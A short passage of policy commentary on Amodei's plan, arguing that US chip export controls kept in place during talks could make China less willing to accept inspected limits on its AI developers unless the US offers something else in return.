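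But the same restrictions could make his third step harder. The Chinese government has less reason to accept limits on its developers if it believes the limits are meant to keep them behind. An offer in return, such as access to chips for developers that let inspectors in, would give it more reason to agree. But Amodei's plan keeps the export controls in place during the talks, so the United States would have to offer something else.
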